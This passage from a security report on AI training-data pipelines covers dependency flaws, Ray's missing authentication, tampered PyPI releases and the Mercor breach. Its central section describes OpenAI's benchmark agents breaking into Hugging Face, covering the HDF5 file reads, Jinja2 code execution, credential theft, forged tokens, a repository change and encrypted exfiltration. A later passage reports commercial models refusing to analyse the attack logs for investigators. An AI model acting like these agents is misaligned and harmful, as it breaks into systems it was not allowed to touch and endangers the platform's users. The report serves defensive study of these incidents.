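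Developers also discuss many security problems that never receive a CVE number. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and the GitHub projects linked to its models. They trained a small language model to pick out the discussions about security, which left 312,868. Only 320 of those referred to a CVE.

That total counts posts rather than flaws. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the posts did not describe a security problem. The largest category among the rest was software incompatibility, such as crashes caused by an unsupported file type, which many security teams would treat as an ordinary bug.

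The researchers then read 753 posts and tagged each problem they found. Of roughly 1,500 tags, 201 concerned dependencies, most often outdated packages with known flaws, and only 29 concerned data integrity. In one of those 29 cases, a user of img2dataset, which builds image datasets from lists of web addresses, reported that a dataset contained malicious and phishing links. In another, a post from Open Assistant, a project to build an open chatbot, warned that untrusted machines could tamper with the data. The researchers classed only six solutions under data, and all six protect its confidentiality. The low numbers could mean that tampering is rare or that developers seldom notice it.

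An unsafe model used as a quality filter can also let an attacker into a data pipeline. Nguyen, Le and Babar's *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, many because loading them could run hidden code. A search of public GitHub code for the models' names found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. Excluding models made for testing, the most widely used was a sentiment classifier found in 449 repositories. A data team could easily use such a classifier to label or select text.

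They also analysed how 1,156 Python files used the models. None of the recurring patterns included checking where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that left the reported weakness open. In 48 of these, the developer had explicitly allowed the model to run its own code.

Very little of this code was clearly for data preparation. Hugging Face's Datasets library, which many teams use to download and process training data, was the main framework in only 4 of the 817 repositories analysed. Despite this low count, its default setting matters because it skips checksum verification of downloaded files to save time. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone runs the file, and that the automated scanner that produced the flags can be wrong.

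### Outdated dependencies

A fix protects a pipeline only after someone installs it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the public code of 52 open LLMs. Of these projects, 33 had a file listing the package versions they needed, and 25 of those files allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The Transformers library had the worst result, with 18 of the 22 version requirements for it allowing a vulnerable release.

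Some of these files name one exact version, and others allow a range. Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of the exact versions had known flaws and that 28.5% of the ranges included at least one version that did. The exact versions are arguably still the bigger worry, because anyone who follows a file that names a flawed version will install it, whereas a range usually lets the installer choose a newer one.

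The projects used more data-processing packages than any other kind. These packages had few reported flaws, but those flaws tended to allow code execution or command injection. Machine-learning packages accounted for 91.1% of all reports, and their most common type of flaw was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or hang. A raw count of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger to training data, since a crash stops the work without changing any documents.

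The study didn't test whether each project called the faulty code. The repositories also date from 2021 on average, and a file unedited since a model's release doesn't show what its developers run today.

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) looked at PyPI as a whole and distinguished two kinds of exposure. Exposure is guaranteed when every version of a dependency that a package accepts has a known flaw, because installing the package always brings in the flaw. It is potential when only some of the accepted versions have the flaw.

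Among 378,573 packages, 4,655 (1.2%) had a guaranteed exposure and another 141,044 (37%) had a potential one. The researchers checked for only 67 CVEs and couldn't work out the dependencies of a further 237,693 packages, so these counts probably miss some exposures. But their program also tested each requirement separately, which could produce false reports of potential exposure. If one dependency allows an old version of a package and another requires a newer one, the old version can't be installed, but the program could still report it.

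The vulnerable dependency was on average 4.1 steps down the dependency chain from the package in guaranteed exposures and 6.2 steps in potential ones. Most of the potential exposures came from one library, urllib3, which fetches web pages. In total, 100,213 packages allowed a vulnerable version of it.

A fresh installation normally picks the newest version allowed, so most potential exposures do no harm on a new machine. But Mahon and colleagues point out that Python's installer, pip, leaves an older version in place if it already meets the requirement. Long-lived machines and notebook environments are therefore more likely to keep a faulty version than workers that start from scratch for each job.

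### Measuring the delay

Researchers have measured several different delays, which are easy to confuse. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) covers the main public repository for Java packages. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reviews earlier work, including a study of 450 projects in Java, Python and Ruby.

| Delay | Software studied | Typical length | Source |
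|---|---|---|---|
| From a flaw's first release to its disclosure | Packages used by 52 LLM projects | 56.2 months (median) | Liu and colleagues |
| From disclosure to a fix, if the fix came later | The same packages | 25 days (median) | Liu and colleagues |
| From the fixed release to a project's update | LLM projects that made such updates | 11 days (median) | Liu and colleagues |
| From an available fix to its adoption | Java packages that depend directly on the faulty one | 151 days (median) | *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* |
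| Time to resolve a flaw in a dependency | 450 Java, Python and Ruby projects | 3–5 months, for those resolved | *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* |

The first figure is how long a flaw existed before the public knew about it. Liu and colleagues compare it with the 39 months found in an earlier study of PyPI and suggest that AI packages get less scrutiny. Their data only weakly supports this, because three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the flaws. Django is a web framework and Ansible automates server administration, so neither is specific to AI.

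The 11-day figure covers only the 9 of 52 projects that had merged a change mentioning a security problem, and these tended to be the most popular projects. The slowest recorded update took 502 days. The researchers found these changes by searching for security terms, so they would have missed a maintainer who updated a package without saying why.

Once a fix exists, most of the delay seems to come from dependent software being slow to adopt it. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) examined npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where maintainers released a fix 1.17 days after disclosure on average. Many dependent packages adopted the fix the same day, but 73,155 took longer than a day, some of them much longer. Python maintainers may be slower to release fixes, since the 2024 review cites a finding that developers fixed more than 40% of PyPI flaws only after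 the public announcement.

All of these studies rely on published code, release dates and vulnerability records. None measured what a data team had installed on its workers, so their figures would not include a package that someone added by hand in a notebook or a year-old container image that a company still uses. The 11-day and 151-day figures are the nearest available guides to patch delay in a data pipeline, and they differ by a factor of nearly 14.

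### Ray's missing authentication

Patch delay is meaningful only if the developers agree there is something to patch. Teams send work to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, an interface that runs any code it receives. Until version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending the code. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the flaw's discovery by researchers at the security company Bishop Fox to August 2023, and the first attacks to September. The CVE entry followed in late November. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gave the flaw a score of 9.8 and still listed it as disputed in October 2026.

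Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four other flaws reported at about the same time but did not fix this one. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* says the lack of authentication is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The post argues that Ray exists to run submitted code, so anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it by design. Users must therefore keep untrusted machines from reaching any part of the cluster.

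This position is consistent, and a properly isolated cluster is safe from outsiders. But it leaves the network settings as the only defence, and Wang and colleagues note that many people run such services on open networks without adequate access controls. One wrong firewall rule can then let anyone on the internet run code on the machines that process the data.

The dispute also made the problem harder to notice. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, most static scanning tools, which inspect software without running it, did not alert users to a disputed CVE. In addition, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later releases also lacked authentication, so a team could have upgraded to an unlisted version and remained just as exposed.

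Since version 2.52.0, Ray users can require a secret token from anyone who submits a job, but this is off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered that default as a separate flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the CVE programme rejected the entry in December 2025 because the default was consistent with Anyscale's security model and the entry overlapped with the existing one.

Attackers have used the missing check in at least two large campaigns. Oligo Security identified the first in March 2024, named it ShadowRay, and found that attackers had already compromised thousands of Ray servers. TechTarget reported that some of these servers still held a history of earlier commands, which could reveal storage keys and other secrets that people had typed.

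Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign that their team at Oligo discovered in early November 2025. This time the malware spread by itself, submitting jobs through exposed dashboards and then using Ray's features for distributing work to reach the other machines in each cluster (FastNetMon, *ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole data and used the machines to flood outside websites with traffic. An LLM generated some of the malicious code, according to SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign*. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, reported that established botnet families, which control large numbers of hijacked machines, were also using the flaw by January 2026.

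Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet during the second campaign, compared with a few thousand during the first, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. The count includes any server that outsiders could reach, whether or not attackers had taken it over. It may overstate the number of real clusters, because one cluster can answer at several addresses and researchers sometimes set up decoys to attract attackers. An outside scan also can't show whether a server is preparing a training corpus, answering users' questions or running a student's experiment.

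An attacker who submits a job to a cluster that prepares training data has already met the first of the four conditions for harm to a model. They would often meet the second too, because the job would usually run with the same access as the team's own jobs. But the uses that FastNetMon lists don't include changing training data. Most of these attackers seem to have wanted computing power, which they could sell or use at once. Their activity was also relatively easy to spot, since mining keeps processors busy and flooding a website produces a lot of traffic, while quietly editing a few documents would do neither.

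Internet scans miss private clusters. A Ray cluster behind a company firewall may have no authentication either, which is acceptable under Anyscale's advice. But the firewall doesn't stop code already running inside the network from reaching the cluster. For example, a tampered package on an engineer's machine could submit a job to the cluster as easily as the engineer could.

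## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset processing

Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets so that visitors can see the first rows and search the contents. Its workers therefore routinely parse files written by strangers. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded malicious datasets, used two flaws in the service's loading code to take over workers, and moved from there into the company's internal systems. A firewall could not have kept these files out, because the platform is meant to accept uploads.

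On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as its own models, which it had been testing on a benchmark of hacking ability. The models were running as agents, choosing and carrying out commands without a person directing each step.

Hugging Face published two accounts that differ on how the agents got in. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July while the company was still investigating, described two ways of running code: a dataset loader that accepted remote code, and a template in a dataset's configuration. The fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), followed on 27 July. According to its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the first entry point was a feature of a data format that let the agents read files on the worker, and only the second ran code.

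A team that had read only the first notice, and not the correction, might have switched off remote-code loaders and assumed it was safe, but this would not have stopped the file read. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary based on the first notice, still describes two code-execution flaws.

### A data file that pointed to other files

HDF5 is a file format widely used in science for large numerical arrays. An HDF5 file normally contains its own data, but a feature called external raw storage lets it refer to another file that holds the data instead. A program that opens the first file automatically reads the second.

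On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset whose HDF5 file referred to files on the worker's disk. The worker read those files as rows of data and returned their contents through the public interface for previewing datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the contents included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which the worker kept in its environment variables. The agents also obtained the worker's source code this way.

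Hugging Face's loader checked web addresses in a dataset against a list of permitted ones, but the check ignored local paths, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology company's summary of the later account. The underlying design error was letting an uploaded file determine what the worker would read, using the worker's permissions instead of the uploader's. Unstructured's server-side request flaw works in much the same way, with a web address in place of a file path. Hugging Face's service also showed the result to the uploader, so the agents didn't need any other way to get the secrets out.

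The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, replied that external storage had behaved as documented. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, points out that the HDF5 library ran no attacker code and that Hugging Face closed the gap by changing its own software. Since HDF5 had no corrected version to install, a scanner that looks for outdated packages would not have flagged this feature.

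Anyscale took a similar position on Ray's missing authentication, but Heber accepts that "working as designed" isn't a sufficient answer. An HDF5 file can also refer to outside data through links and virtual datasets, or make the program reading it load a plugin. Heber advises services that accept strangers' files to reject external storage unless they need it, and to give the program that reads the files as little disk access as possible. The group wants HDF5 to have a setting for untrusted files that would deny all such references by default.

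OpenAI's report mentions a separate HDF5 technique, used on the same day, that made a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory. Heber's reply, which covers what the group knew on 30 July, doesn't address it. The defence that the format worked as documented would be hard to apply here, because reading past the end of a block of memory is ordinarily a bug.

### A configuration that ran as code

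Jinja2 is a Python library for filling in templates. A developer writes a template with marked gaps, and Jinja2 fills each gap with a value or the result of an expression. Without restrictions, an expression can reach ordinary Python functions, and through them the operating system. This access causes no trouble as long as the developer writes the template and outsiders supply only the values.

In Hugging Face's loader, outsiders could supply the template too. A dataset's configuration could use a format from fsspec, a Python library that gives programs one way to open files in many kinds of storage. The format describes where the pieces of a dataset are, and the description can contain Jinja2 expressions. The loader evaluated these expressions without a sandbox to limit what they could do. A file that looked like a list of locations could therefore contain a program, which the worker would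 run while locating the data. As with the flaws in Ray and Parquet, a filter that examined the documents would have run too late to stop it.

According to OpenAI's report, an agent first established that the method would work, and an agent used it to run a command later on 11 July. Having the worker's source code may have helped the agents, since both flaws were in the same loader. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

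### From a worker to the internal clusters

The workers ran on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The agents used one worker to gain full control of the machine it ran on. They also obtained that machine's temporary credentials from the cloud metadata endpoint.

The agents' largest gain came from a configuration mistake unrelated to datasets. Hugging Face managed its clusters through a shared connector, and someone had accidentally given the connector's account unrestricted administrator rights. The agents obtained the account's credential late on 11 July. noze says this gave them administrator access to several internal clusters. OpenAI's report lists only administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged container in another. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from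 running code in one worker to this level of control.

The agents also collected other keys, including one for the company's private network and one that signs identity tokens. The signing key let them make valid tokens instead of stealing them. They also gained permission to write to Hugging Face's source code. They downloaded four private code repositories, modified one, and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase. This caused the automated build system to run a small program that sent a signal over the network. The request was closed and its branch deleted before anything was merged or released, but a flaw in a data tool had brought the agents close to being able to publish a tampered release.

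Hugging Face considers the individual weaknesses familiar. In the extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and says a capable human attacker could also have exploited them. Only unsafe dataset processing is specific to data preparation, while the other weaknesses explain why the intrusion spread so far beyond a compromised preview worker.

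### Detection and investigation

Hugging Face, which uses an LLM to sort through security alerts, said in its first disclosure that its monitoring detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. But the system did not rate the result as critical, so it did not page the staff on call, according to ZenML's LLMOps case study *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). noze instead blames a failure to correlate the alerts, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's statement. Both summaries say the alerts did not get the priority they needed.

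The weekend of 11 and 12 July probably made this worse. Once engaged, the security team traced the intrusion to the code that processed dataset configurations, shut that code down and cut off access to the internal network. The last recorded action was on Monday, 13 July, at 14:14 UTC. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

The agents had not been especially quiet. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study by the security company HiddenLayer of files the agents left in two public repositories, found that they attacked six copies of the same container within six minutes and got identical output each time. They also wrote the same tools repeatedly. This activity, like the mining on hijacked Ray clusters, was much noisier than data poisoning would be, so its detection is only modest evidence that Hugging Face would have noticed altered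 documents.

The investigators had more than 17,000 events to analyse. noze's daily figures add up to 17,613 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July. About 4,900 took place in the two days before that, when, according to OpenAI, the agents had not yet uploaded the first malicious dataset, so the total overstates the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. The total also includes only the actions that the investigators could recover from the company's logs and from records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

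Hugging Face gave this material to LLM-based analysis agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events and listed the credentials involved. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempts failed because commercial models refused to process real attack code, apparently because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. ZenML names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. SANS Internet Storm Center advises teams to test their chosen model on real malicious material before they need it.

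The agents had encrypted much of what they sent out, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. The investigators could read the rest only after working out the encryption scheme and its key. A team that relied on the simple search would have left many exposed credentials off its list to revoke.

### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the two known entry points: it stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations and changed how its software handles external references in HDF5 files.

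Most of the other repairs would limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw. Hugging Face blocked all its containers from reaching the cloud metadata endpoint and gave each cluster separate credentials, so a key stolen from one should no longer open the others. It replaced keys even for clusters the agents had not entered, and rebuilt the compromised core clusters from scratch. It also added a way to flag tokens used from unexpected places, and high-severity alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

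### What the agents reached, and the evidence against tampering

Hugging Face later reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmark or a related one. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset service. OpenAI reported that agents also copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

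In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the platform. By 27 July, it was making the firmer claim that the intrusion had affected no customer-facing content beyond the five datasets.

According to noze, the finding is based on several checks. Published container images and packages matched their expected checksums, which is strong evidence provided the expected values came from somewhere the agents couldn't edit. The investigators also concluded that the agents had read the dataset service's internal database but never written to it, and network logs showed no bulk copying.

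The source code review is harder to interpret. noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches, yet OpenAI says that the agents modified a private repository and opened a pull request from a branch. Both statements could be true if the review covered only changes that remained after the clean-up. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked write access.

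These checks work better for software than for data, because a published package should never change and one checksum is enough to test it. A dataset's owner can edit it at any time, so an investigator has to decide which edits were genuine. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each dataset, but the agents could forge identity tokens. OpenAI's report describes an agent using a forged token to download a private file from a user's account. If a token like that also allowed writing, a malicious edit might look like the owner's.

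Other people could also have exploited the breach, because anyone could open the two repositories during the intrusion. HiddenLayer recovered 510 files from them, including a cloud credential that remained valid for at least three hours after the agents posted it and a database credential with no expiry date. If someone else had used these credentials, the agents' records would not have shown it, so Hugging Face would have had to find that activity in its platform logs. HiddenLayer also found signs that a container image had been changed, but couldn't determine why. The recovered files cover less than nine hours of the campaign, and many are encrypted.

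The agents were searching for benchmark solutions and had no evident reason to corrupt anyone's training data. But on 10 July, before the agents attacked the loader, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, so the agents could probably have changed any dataset those accounts could edit.

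## Attacks through tampered releases of data and machine-learning packages

Earlier in 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, other attackers published tampered releases of packages that teams use to build training data and models. Three cases are well documented: LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March, elementary-data 0.23.3 on 24 April, and PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had access to its source code but never used it to publish a tampered release.

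LiteLLM passes a program's requests to language models from many companies. elementary-data monitors the tables in a data warehouse, the central database a company uses for analysis, and reports failed tests and unusual changes. PyTorch Lightning organises the code that trains a model. It runs after data preparation, but training still has to read the finished dataset.

An older case involved PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch distributed from its own index. In December 2022 someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. Sophos quotes PyTorch's explanation that PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index, so users received the impostor. According to PyTorch, this affected Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December, but not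 users of the stable version.

The impostor package collected system information and files and hid them in network lookups (Wiz, 2022). Its creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and, according to SecurityWeek, registered the new name on PyPI. This attacker needed no access to PyTorch's accounts and left the genuine torchtriton untouched. The 2026 attackers instead put their code into new versions of the genuine packages, which is harder.

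### How the attackers gained the power to publish

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that searches software for known flaws. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to the official advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a valid token to copy the new secrets during that time.

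On 19 March the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub action, which other projects use to run the scanner. A tag points to one state of the code, so a project that requested a version it had used for months could receive malicious code. The advisory lists the remaining tag as safe, because GitHub's protection against changing published releases covered it.

LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to scan its own software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses that together exposed the project's publishing keys through the scanner. The build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for PyPI and two container registries. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials during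 a scan. The attacker then uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI. The public source code never contained the malware, so users could not have found it by reviewing that code.

*elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR* (Sharma, 2026) traces the attack on elementary-data to a comment that a two-day-old GitHub account posted on an open pull request. One of the project's automated workflows copied the text of each comment into a shell script. This comment contained a command, and the workflow ran it with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker therefore didn't have to steal a maintainer's credentials first.

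The attacker used that token to create a commit outside any branch, label it version 0.23.3 and start the project's normal release process. The package reached PyPI ten minutes after the comment appeared. GitHub displayed the commit with a "Verified" badge, and Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP's Supply Chain Attacks* notes that the package passed PyPI's standard checks because the project's own system had built it. Cesarano and Monperrus had warned of this weakness in signatures. A person would have been more likely to spot the problem, because the title and description of the GitHub release were random letters.

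Snyk's *Malicious Release of elementary-data PyPI Package Steals Cloud Credentials from Data Engineers* (2026) recommends replacing stored publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. This would have helped LiteLLM more than elementary-data, because elementary-data's legitimate workflow published the malicious release and would have received a short-lived credential too.

It is still uncertain how the attacker published the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa found no GitHub release matching either version, and signs that the attacker had built them on a different machine from the genuine ones. Lightning's normal process also uploads three related packages within five seconds of each other, but in the attack only `lightning` appeared. Costa concludes that the attacker probably bypassed the build system using valid publishing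 credentials, which could have come from a leaked token, a hijacked account or an infected workstation.

Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the two malicious releases to a compromised publisher account. But Lightning AI, the package's developer, still described the cause as under investigation when it last updated its advisory on 12 May (reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508*, 2026).

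The attacker may also have controlled one of the project's GitHub accounts. When an outside researcher posted a warning on GitHub, an account associated with the project closed it within about a minute and replied with a meme reading "SILENCE DEVELOPER".

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to tamper with further releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware collects publishing keys from developers' machines and attackers use them to compromise more packages. LiteLLM (2026) reported that another of its releases was compromised in October.

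### When the malicious code ran

Two of the releases used Python start-up files. Whenever Python starts, it reads the files ending in `.pth` among the installed packages. These files normally list extra folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, before it runs the user's own program.

An attacker can fit an entire program on one line of a `.pth` file. In elementary-data, `elementary.pth` was a single line of about 245 kilobytes, most of it encoded text. LiteLLM 1.82.8 had a similar file, `litellm_init.pth`.

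A start-up file runs in every Python process that uses the same installation, even if the program never imports the package. If a team had installed elementary-data on a worker but never used it there, the malware would still have run each time the worker started a Python job.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in the proxy server, the part that lets many programs share one connection to the models. This version had no start-up file, and the code ran when a program imported the proxy server, so some machines could have installed 1.82.7 without running the malware.

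The malware in Lightning ran when a program imported the package. Nineteen added lines started a background thread that downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run an 11-megabyte script. The added code discarded any output that might have alerted the user. Costa found that the attacker had removed debugging messages between the two versions, which were about an hour apart. This suggests a person was adjusting the attack by hand.

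### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM's maintainers say the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, with a user first reporting them a little over an hour in and PyPI quarantining them a little over an hour after that.

PyPI's longer estimate of how long the malicious versions were available is more likely to be right. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. Over PyPI's longer period, it would be about 780 a minute, a plausible share of normal traffic. The maintainers also cautiously advise users to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

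PyPI estimates from the same numbers that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations got the newest version automatically. The official LiteLLM container image was not affected because it used pinned versions of its dependencies.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000 downloads, but refers to one compromised version, not two. Neither count shows how many victims there were, because an automated build system can download the same package many times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* puts the impact at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these figures come from an AI-generated summary that doesn't explain how they were counted.

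A mistake by the attackers helped researchers find the LiteLLM malware. According to Trend Micro, it launched copies of itself in an endless loop until the machine crashed. Trend Micro argues that better-written malware would still be stealing secrets unnoticed, but that seems too pessimistic. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, attackers published a tampered release of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI received the first report of it after 1 hour and 45 minutes, although researchers were already watching for this campaign by then.

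The elementary-data release stayed available much longer. OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026) records it as available from 22:20 UTC on 24 April until 9:45 the next morning, nearly eleven and a half hours. Masiero, in *Script Injection and Data Theft*, gives the same removal time. Snyk estimates eight to ten hours, but the earliest removal time it gives would make it ten and a half.

The attacker published the package late on a Friday evening UTC, and the first user report came at 6:18 on Saturday morning. Timestamps in OSV's entry suggest that an automated scanner flagged the package within 34 minutes of its release. But the public database of malicious packages didn't import that result until 27 April, two days after the maintainers removed the package.

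PyPI quarantined the malicious Lightning versions within hours, according to Costa. OSV's entry lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, but Costa found that only `lightning` had malicious versions. A team that relied on the OSV entry alone could have searched for the wrong package.

### What the malware took

All three payloads collected credentials. The one in LiteLLM searched for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

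Trend Micro counted more than 80 file locations that the elementary-data malware was built to search. If the malware found AWS credentials, it also used them to request every secret they could read in Amazon's Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords centrally. Removing passwords from the worker's disk would therefore not have protected them if the worker had permission to fetch them.

Snyk also lists data warehouse passwords, including those in the settings file of dbt, the data-transformation tool that elementary-data works with. Sharma and Trend Micro both found that the malware took `.env` files, where teams often keep such passwords, but neither lists the dbt file.

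Snyk describes the attack as aimed at data engineers, but the evidence is mixed because the malware also collected cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro found the same contact identifier in the malware for elementary-data, LiteLLM and Xinference, a package for running models. It attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a financially motivated group. The group therefore probably put a general-purpose collection tool in a package whose users happened to have valuable data warehouse credentials.

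The Lightning malware contained code to steal cloud credentials and the tokens developers use to publish software. It could also write to GitHub repositories, and Sonatype says it published infected versions of other packages. The reported targets of tampering were code and packages, not datasets. Costa treats TeamPCP's claim of responsibility as unverified.

| Release | How the attacker could publish | When the code ran | Time available | Who was exposed |
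|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Credentials taken through Trivy | When a program imported the proxy server | 2 h 32 min | Users who installed it and ran the proxy code |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Credentials taken through Trivy | Whenever Python started | 2 h 32 min | Anyone who installed it |
| elementary-data 0.23.3 | A comment that ran as code in the project's workflow | Whenever Python started | About 11 h 25 min | Anyone who installed it or ran the matching container image |
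| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | Probably valid credentials of unknown origin | When a program imported the package | Hours | Users who imported it |

The attacker's release process also replaced the elementary-data container image labelled `latest`, so a team that had pinned its Python package versions could still have received the malware if it used that image.

### LiteLLM's place in labelling and synthetic data

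A team generating synthetic data may send millions of prompts to models from several companies, each with its own interface and access key. LiteLLM lets the team change models without rewriting its code. Integrity360, a security company, says LiteLLM also retries failed requests, switches to another model when one is unavailable and tracks costs. LiteLLM needs the keys to all the model services the team uses, so it is an unusually valuable target for credential theft.

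Labelling work can involve the same kind of traffic, such as when a team asks a language model to suggest labels for people to correct or to grade answers that people have written. A team can also install LiteLLM without choosing to, because MLflow and DSPy, a framework for building LLM programs, depend on it. NVIDIA's Data Designer once did too.

Generated text passes through LiteLLM in a synthetic-data pipeline, much as extracted text passes through Trafilatura, so malicious code in LiteLLM could change some of the answers without a storage key. The published analyses of the March malware do not describe such a function, but someone with the same publishing access could have added one.

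### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, is the best-documented victim of the LiteLLM attack. It recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and assess training material, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In April it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

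Mercor completed its investigation in June. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, says an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently a confusion with Trivy. It doesn't explain what Mercor used LiteLLM for.

In a separate public statement, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

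The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen much more data, up to four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but Mercor's June statements give no volume, and the breakdown comes from court filings and the hackers.

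Lapsus$ published samples, apparently including internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it more likely that the group had some genuine data, but they don't confirm the total. Nolan couldn't establish how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, although researchers believed the group had started working with TeamPCP.

A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and said it was investigating (Bindley, *USA*, 2026, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article). OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web. By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, many of them about workers' personal information.

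The AI developers seem to have worried most about losing their training methods. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed how they select data, their instructions for labelling it, and their training strategies. In its statements, Mercor doesn't say whether the intruder took any of this. The information would help competitors and could also help someone poison a dataset, because it's easier to write a document that will pass a filter if you know what the filter accepts.

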